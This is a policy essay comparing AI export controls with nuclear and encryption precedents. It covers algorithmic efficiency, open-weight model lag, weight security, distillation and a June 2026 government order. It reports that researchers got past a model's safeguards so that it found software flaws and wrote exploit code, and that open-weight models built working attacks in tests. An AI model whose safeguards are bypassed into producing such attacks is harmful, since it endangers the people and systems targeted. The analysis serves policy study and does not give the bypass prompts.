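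The United States' large lead over China in chips has so far come with a much smaller lead in models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing power and that its leading developers are six to nine months ahead. That is a real advantage over a rival state, especially if Parrack is right that chips will matter more as AI takes over research. But it falls well short of the control that plutonium offers, since a country without the material can't build a bomb at all.

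## Algorithmic progress: a threshold that keeps falling

Controlling plutonium limits bomb-making because physics roughly fixes how much of it a bomb needs. The training compute needed for a given AI ability isn't fixed, because developers keep finding methods that get the same result with less. A limit on chips that blocks a dangerous model today may therefore fail to block an equally dangerous one in three years.

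### Effective compute

Effective compute puts hardware and methods on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a baseline year, where it is set to 1. If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the baseline year's methods.

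The same relation shows how much physical compute a fixed level of ability will take later. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train can be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. At the rate per chip used earlier, finishing the original run in 65 days takes about 44,500 chips, and training an equally able model in the same time three years later takes about 1,650.

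The November 2026 rule on rented chips has the same problem. The 760 H100s at its threshold would now need almost four years to train the example model with 400 billion weights. If efficiency tripled each year, they could train an equally capable model in five months by late 2028, and in under two months a year after that. The rule might still obstruct frontier training by then, but no longer the training of a model this capable.

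A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep one ability out of reach, but each cut would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rule. Raising the limit to follow the frontier would keep the number of regulated developers small but leave the dangerous abilities of a few years earlier uncontrolled.

### How fast efficiency improves

The tripling is an assumption, and the real rate is hard to measure. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. To these they fitted scaling laws, equations that relate a model's size and training data to how well it predicts text, and allowed efficiency to change over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about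 every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that developers' growing use of compute had improved performance even more than better methods had.

The later models in the data were also larger, so some of the apparent improvement in methods may be an effect of size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the total gain by about a factor of ten.

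Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead. They took a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers arrived in 2017. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Even with other researchers' estimates for techniques the experiments left out, the total gain at small scale stayed under 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' figures imply about 22,000-fold.

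Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loose standard of accuracy and 29-fold at a stricter one that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating this trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Dividing compute better between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. With smaller improvements included, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

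The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

| Rate | Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²³ |

After three years, the effects of the fastest and slowest rates of algorithmic progress differ 25-fold, so nobody can say with much confidence when a particular threshold will stop working.

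Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate is plausible, partly because it is close to Ho and colleagues' figure after Whitfill's correction. But their largest model had only 29 million weights, and they extrapolated from it across several orders of magnitude. They warn that the result is sensitive to the slope they measured for LSTMs. Their analysis also stops at 2023, and they ran no experiments on training data, though they cite Patel and Han's September 2026 argument that progress in the first phase of training comes mostly from data.

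### What scale-dependence means for small developers

Developers with little compute have gained much less from better methods than the headline figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that would come from ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

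This does not keep old frontier models out of reach, however. For someone trying to reproduce a particular ability, the efficiency gain that matters is the one at the scale where that ability appears. If the ability once took 10²⁶ FLOP, a newcomer benefits from the larger savings available to big training runs, provided it has the compute that is still required. Scale-dependence is therefore a real obstacle for a group with a few dozen chips, but a much smaller one for a company or government with several thousand.

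The choice of baseline may matter more. Most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, which frontier developers gave up years ago. A model trained in 2026 is already a transformer, so only newer methods can reduce the compute needed to reproduce it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. As these models get larger, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. The past rate is therefore weak evidence about how fast today's thresholds will fall. They might hold for several years and then drop sharply when someone finds an improvement as large as the transformer was.

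Controls on compute might delay the discovery of better algorithms. Improvements that help at large scale can show little benefit in small experiments, so a developer with few chips may not recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. But once a competitor with more chips publishes a method, the developer with fewer chips can use it too.

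### Two effects of better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when everyone can use the same improvements. Their model has two steps. Money buys a quantity of compute at the current price of hardware, and algorithms convert that compute into performance:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ is the conversion from dollars to operations and fₐ the conversion from operations to performance. Both improve over time, and this has two effects:

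- **Access effect.** A given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect.** A given investment buys more performance, so those who were already ahead can go further.

Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had first described these effects for methods that need less data.

According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware became cheaper and algorithms improved. Export controls can keep a buyer from getting the cheaper hardware, but they do little to keep the buyer from getting the better algorithms.

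Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴, and efficiency triples each year for both. After a little over four years, the follower can match the leader's original model. But by then the leader, using the same physical compute as before, has 100 times its original effective compute, so the follower is still a factor of 100 behind. The gap widens if the leader also buys more chips or keeps some of its methods secret. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" largely for this reason.

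Controlling compute can therefore preserve a lead, but it cannot cap what others achieve. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small relative advantage can bring outsized rewards in direct competition. But the follower in the example gets the leader's original abilities, including any dangerous ones, in about four years, whether or not the leader has advanced further by then.

A lead can also stop mattering once performance on a task nears its limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement adds almost nothing, and followers have caught up. If a harmful task has a similar limit, the leader's better model may be no more dangerous than the follower's.

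### Compute spent on answers

A threshold based on training also misses the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can let one work for longer or try again after a failure. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute for the first phase of training. Reasoning models also cost more per answer.

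That is still far less compute than training takes. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP for each weight, so the model with 400 billion weights would use about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to produce 100 million tokens. Its training took 450,000 times as much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which an attack on a simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

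Repeated attempts are especially useful when success is easy to check, as with an attack program that either works or doesn't. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 30 attempts would produce at least one success about 96 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in a controlled test in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

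More tokens can't make up for every weakness. In the simulated 32-step network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. At that point a better model still helped more than a longer run, so training thresholds do capture something important, but they don't give a fixed measure of what a model can do when someone pays to run it for longer.

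### How many months open-weight models are behind

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how quickly abilities spread in practice. Recent estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months. Algorithmic efficiency is only part of the explanation, since followers also buy chips and learn from the leaders' outputs through distillation.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using a general index of AI ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one on 3 December 2026, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was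 177 days behind.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for open-weight models in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that uses only cyber tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models in October scored 171.

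The two estimates differ partly because Epoch AI published its figure on 16 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so it was judging a different model. The date also matters for a single model. Kimi was 64 days behind on the day of its release and 93 days behind a month later, only because time had passed.

The measured lag also depends on what is tested. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag across all abilities at four months, shorter than its later figure for cyber. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Within cybersecurity, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because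 it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Some benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

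Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which made Mythos and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos on Epoch AI's index, but a model that is weaker overall can still be capable enough to build such attacks, and the Firefox test suggests that GLM-5.3 sometimes is.

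The American lead over China in chips, sevenfold by Dan Wang's estimate, buys so little time partly because the frontier moves fast. If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the follower's lag in years is

lag = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 12-fold, and a country with a sevenfold disadvantage in chips lags by about nine months. Doubling that disadvantage would require drastically tighter export controls and add only about three months to the lag. The calculation is rough because it treats national totals as if they were single training runs, but it shows why tightening chip controls brings diminishing returns in delay. It also suggests that controls would cause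 longer delays if growth slowed. If compute budgets were frozen while efficiency kept tripling each year, the same sevenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of nearly two years.

Models that match older frontier abilities are also getting easier to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

### Know-how leaked in the nuclear field too

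Nuclear suppliers also tried to withhold a method, the gas centrifuge, and their secrets leaked. One engineer, Gernot Zippe, carried some of the know-how out of the Soviet Union, where he had helped solve the problem of reliable bearings as an Austrian prisoner of war. Wood and colleagues recount that American intelligence intercepted him after his release in 1956, and that he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. A new generation of centrifuges in the United States and western Europe followed.

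Many later programmes needed no such expert. In a study of centrifuge programmes that drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). Kemp told MIT News that technology had once been a barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

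Kemp stresses that the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same, and that the barrier fell because engineering skills and machine tools improved around the world. In AI, developers are improving and the task is also getting easier, which helps explain why abilities spread in months instead of decades.

Some states failed even after the technology had become accessible. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose institutions could not run a research programme well enough. AI has a similar barrier. Training a large model is difficult engineering, and Pilz and colleagues caution that owning the chips does not guarantee a good result. But this barrier hinders only people who have to train a model themselves, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip that step.

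## Model weights: an item that can be copied

A group can also steal a model instead of training one, and weights are in one way harder to guard than plutonium. Inspectors may notice that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, although measurement error at large plants can hide small losses. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the only evidence is in records of who read the file and how much data left the building.

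The file's size gives some protection. A model with two trillion weights at one byte each takes up two terabytes. An ordinary data-centre link, at 10 gigabits a second, could send that out in about 27 minutes, but a company can make theft much slower by using hardware to cap outgoing traffic. Suppose the servers that hold the weights produce 100,000 tokens of answers a second, which is about 400 kilobytes of text. If the cap were twice that rate, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need nearly two months to copy the weights.

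*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommended hardware limits of this kind. Some of the experts interviewed for the report thought these limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

### Release, theft and distillation

A model's abilities can spread when its developer publishes the weights, when someone steals them, or when a competitor trains another model on the original's outputs (distillation). Different controls apply to each route.

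| Route | What the recipient gets | Controls that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The model itself | Rules that bind the developer before publication |
| Theft | The model itself | Security at the developer and everyone it trusts with a copy |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Checks on customers, limits on use, detection of suspicious accounts |

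Export licensing does little to prevent theft because thieves ignore it, and even the best security doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can undo an open release.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two cases are a Meta model that leaked in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given its model's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

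### Securing the file

RAND's study drew on interviews with about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It set out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
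| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all networks, eight independent layers |

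In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Part of the difficulty is that customers expect a model to be available online at all hours, so the company can't lock every copy in an isolated room. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking no system would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

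Developers publish few details of their security, so outsiders have to estimate it. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale in 2026, which would leave them exposed to states. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were just finishing SL2. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy requires protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry protect against chief executives too, and mentions SL4.

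Attack Surface AI also describes an incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but as with the Meta and Mistral leaks, the weak point was an outsider the developer had trusted.

RAND defined its security levels by attacker, so the measures each level requires will grow as attackers improve. The think tank IFP expects AI models to strengthen less-resourced attackers, according to its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. Anthropic seems to be reacting to a similar concern. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies offensive cyber ability as the biggest driver of changes in Anthropic's report, including in its appendix on weight security. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026,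 which is progress, but writing down requirements is far from meeting them in a working data centre.

Weights are at least easier to guard than ideas. A company can keep its weights on a few machines and watch those machines closely. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, says research insights are hard to protect because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and because a short conversation can convey some of them.

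### Distillation without the file

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

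Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the totals don't show how much ability those companies gained. Fortune (2026) also questioned where theft ends and standard practice begins, since developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic complains that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It is also concerned about safety, because a distilled model is unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards.

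Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because training on the outputs can take few chips. Suppose each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, for a total of 32 billion. Training the earlier example model, with 400 billion weights, on that much text would take about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.2 percent of the computation used in its original training, and 64 chips could do it in 35 days. Using the outputs to set tasks for trial-and-error training could take far more. The distiller also needs a good starting model, but anyone can download one. Chip controls would mostly affect trial-and-error training and the making of the starting model.

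Knowing the customers is the more direct control. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the account types that distillers most often abused, and it shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. Closing an account, however, doesn't take back the answers its user has already received. Some American officials wanted to go further and restrict Chinese open models in retaliation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Such restrictions might deter future distillation, but they would not remove distilled abilities from models that people have already downloaded.

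### The encryption precedent

The American encryption controls that Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a warning also covered something people could copy. Until late 1996 the government listed most encryption software as a munition, and exporting a strong version required a State Department licence. Companies could get approval fairly easily for products with 40-bit keys, so many sold a weaker version abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying values on spare computers.

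The controls exempted books, so in 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but classed a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. The next year MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, an email encryption program, as a book that anyone abroad could scan. Federal prosecutors investigated PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, from 1993 until January 1996, when they closed the case without charges.

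Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was expression and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide how far the government could still regulate it.

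By then the government was already relaxing the policy. President Clinton had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. In January 2000 new rules let companies export most retail products after a single review and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government. The rules changed partly because of the lawsuits and partly because foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, so the controls were losing American software makers business without keeping encryption from anyone.

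The argument from foreign supply applies well to AI, since Chinese developers publish models only months behind the frontier. The problem of cheaper computing overtaking a fixed technical limit applies too. But one programmer could write PGP, while only a few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government has far fewer publishers to regulate. PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas just holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in practice an operator would use four servers with eight chips each. A control on chips therefore still has some effect after the model file has spread, which was never true of encryption.

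### After publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The American chip rule of January 2025 reflected that loss of control. It required a licence to export closed weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not control open weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. China's draft controls of October 2026 likewise exempt published technology.

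It makes little sense to license the export of a file that is already on public websites. But the exemption also let developers avoid the licence by publishing their weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the rule left most open-source development uncontrolled. To close that gap, a government would have to regulate the decision to publish, which is as much a domestic matter as an export one.

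Once a model's weights are in circulation, the state can still regulate chips and the companies that run models for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This also applies to open-weight models when customers rent them from a host, as many do because they lack the hardware, but not when a criminal group runs the model on its own servers.

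### Would a licence to publish survive in court?

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights would raise the same First Amendment question as the encryption rules. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as pure speech. If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and use the narrowest means available.

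Rozenshtein's distinction is plausible, since nobody reads two trillion numbers the way they read a program. But the distinction is not sharp, because researchers do study published weights to learn how models work. No appeals court ruling on source code settles the question.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way. When the government requires a licence to publish, American courts have usually looked for a quick decision, prompt review by a judge and a burden of proof on the government. The Supreme Court set out these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, and the panel in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules did not meet that standard.

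This is sensible advice, since delay harms a developer less than an outright refusal, and a court might strike down a regime without safeguards the first time it was challenged. But the advice fits badly with the White House's unpublished testing framework, which Conner describes as de facto licensing, because a developer would have to go to court over a classified test.

### Could a government ban open weights?

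In July 2026 Lawfare relayed a report that leading American developers or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. Whether a government could implement a ban depends on whom the ban covers.

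- **American developers.** A ban on publishing could work, because few companies train frontier models and all of them have a lot to lose.
- **American hosts and businesses.** The government could order websites to remove foreign models and cloud companies to stop running them. Most large firms would comply.
- **Individuals.** Enforcement would be close to impossible against someone who had saved a copy or downloaded one from abroad.
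- **Foreign developers.** Washington can't stop them from publishing. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, and only Beijing could have prevented it.

A purely American ban would therefore be most effective at restricting the people least likely to misuse a model. It could also reduce American influence. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models themselves, and that shutting down American open-weight work would push them towards Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them, which creates its own dependency.

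Licensing exports model by model is a difficult compromise. Another article in Just Security observes that a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded the file, and the model would then no longer be open. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but wants open-weight developers to have the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones. That seems the most workable option because it applies before release, when the developer still has control. Developers would have to test a model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards, and withhold it if it would then be too dangerous. Foreign releases would still limit the rule's effect.

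### What a copied file leaves out

The best reply to this pessimism is that the weights are only part of the capability. Running a model at scale also requires chips for as long as it runs, and copying the weights doesn't provide the chips.

Serving a large population takes far more hardware than running a single copy of the model. Suppose an operator runs the two-trillion-weight model on 32 H100s, that every weight takes part in producing each token, and that the chips work at a quarter of the rate assumed earlier for training. They would produce about 800 tokens a second, or 69 million a day. Serving a billion people 10,000 tokens a day each would take about 4.6 million chips, a fifth of Nvidia's output for 2026. A state that stole the file could not match the owner's business, or run as many AI researchers as the owner could, without a comparable amount of hardware.

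Small users need much less. The simulated network attack in the AI Security Institute's test used up to 100 million tokens, which the same 32 chips could produce in about 35 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $2,200. The November 2026 rule's limit on rented chips, roughly 760 H100s, is enough for 23 such clusters. So the need for chips gives little protection against a group that wants to do a few very harmful things.

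Falling running costs weaken that protection further. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $500 for 100 million. The institute estimated that a full attempt with the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $46 in 2026. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and ways of counting, but the newer model is also much more capable.

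Most of the reduction in the hardware needed comes from newer models that do the same job with fewer weights. Storing each weight of the stolen model in half a byte halves the memory needed, with some loss of quality, but the model still has two trillion weights. If the number of chips needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a task that took 32 chips would take about four after two years and little more than one after three. By then a small group would not need to steal the original, provided somebody had published a newer model that could do the job.

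Between states, cheaper running doesn't erase an advantage in chips, because it helps both sides equally.

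## Is using a hosted model an export?

A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers avoids most of the copying problem, but people in other countries can still use the model. Export controls might let a government decide which of those people can use it. These controls mostly cover transfers of goods and information, but in June 2026 the US government applied them to two models whose customers never received the weights.

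### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the chip controls, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A technical drawing of a controlled machine tool could fall under them in four ways:

- **Export.** An American company emails the drawing to a factory in Malaysia.
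- **Re-export.** The factory sends the drawing on to Vietnam.
- **In-country transfer.** The factory gives the drawing to another Malaysian company, or starts using it for a different purpose.
- **Deemed export.** The American company shows the drawing to an Indian engineer in its Texas office. The law treats this as an export to India.

Deemed-export rules deal with knowledge that leaves with a person, as centrifuge designs left the Netherlands with A. Q. Khan. With few exceptions, they apply to anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, so an engineer on a work visa counts as foreign.

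A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access reveals nothing. The deemed-export rules also do not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

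Suppose a programmer in Canada sends a question to a model hosted in the United States. The provider's servers run the model and send back text. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes, a hundred-millionth the size of the weights of the model in the earlier example. The programmer never sees the weights or the source code.

Whether anything has been exported depends on what the government claims to control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities.

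| Possible export | Who receives it | Fit with existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach the file | Good |
| The model's answers | The user who asked | Arguable, depending on the answer |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

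Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models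 stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not provide the same exemptions for Fable 5. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

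The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in remarks that Rozenshtein quotes. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a reluctant last resort.

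In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic added that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent every bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

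Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the order did not keep foreign attackers from getting anything shown in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the tests do not settle whether a better bypass could have reached the much stronger abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, which the government could reasonably worry about. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 had completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A general concern about cyber ability would have justified looking at that model too.

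### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment normally required for a new rule. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter relied on two provisions.

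Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations is a catch-all control, which requires a licence because of an item's end use or end user, even if the item is on no list. It applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

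Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer with no connection to the countries listed in section 744.22, and the law firm knows of no precedent for applying that section so broadly. Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it is the better basis for a worldwide order, but it gives power only over exports, re-exports and transfers of technology.

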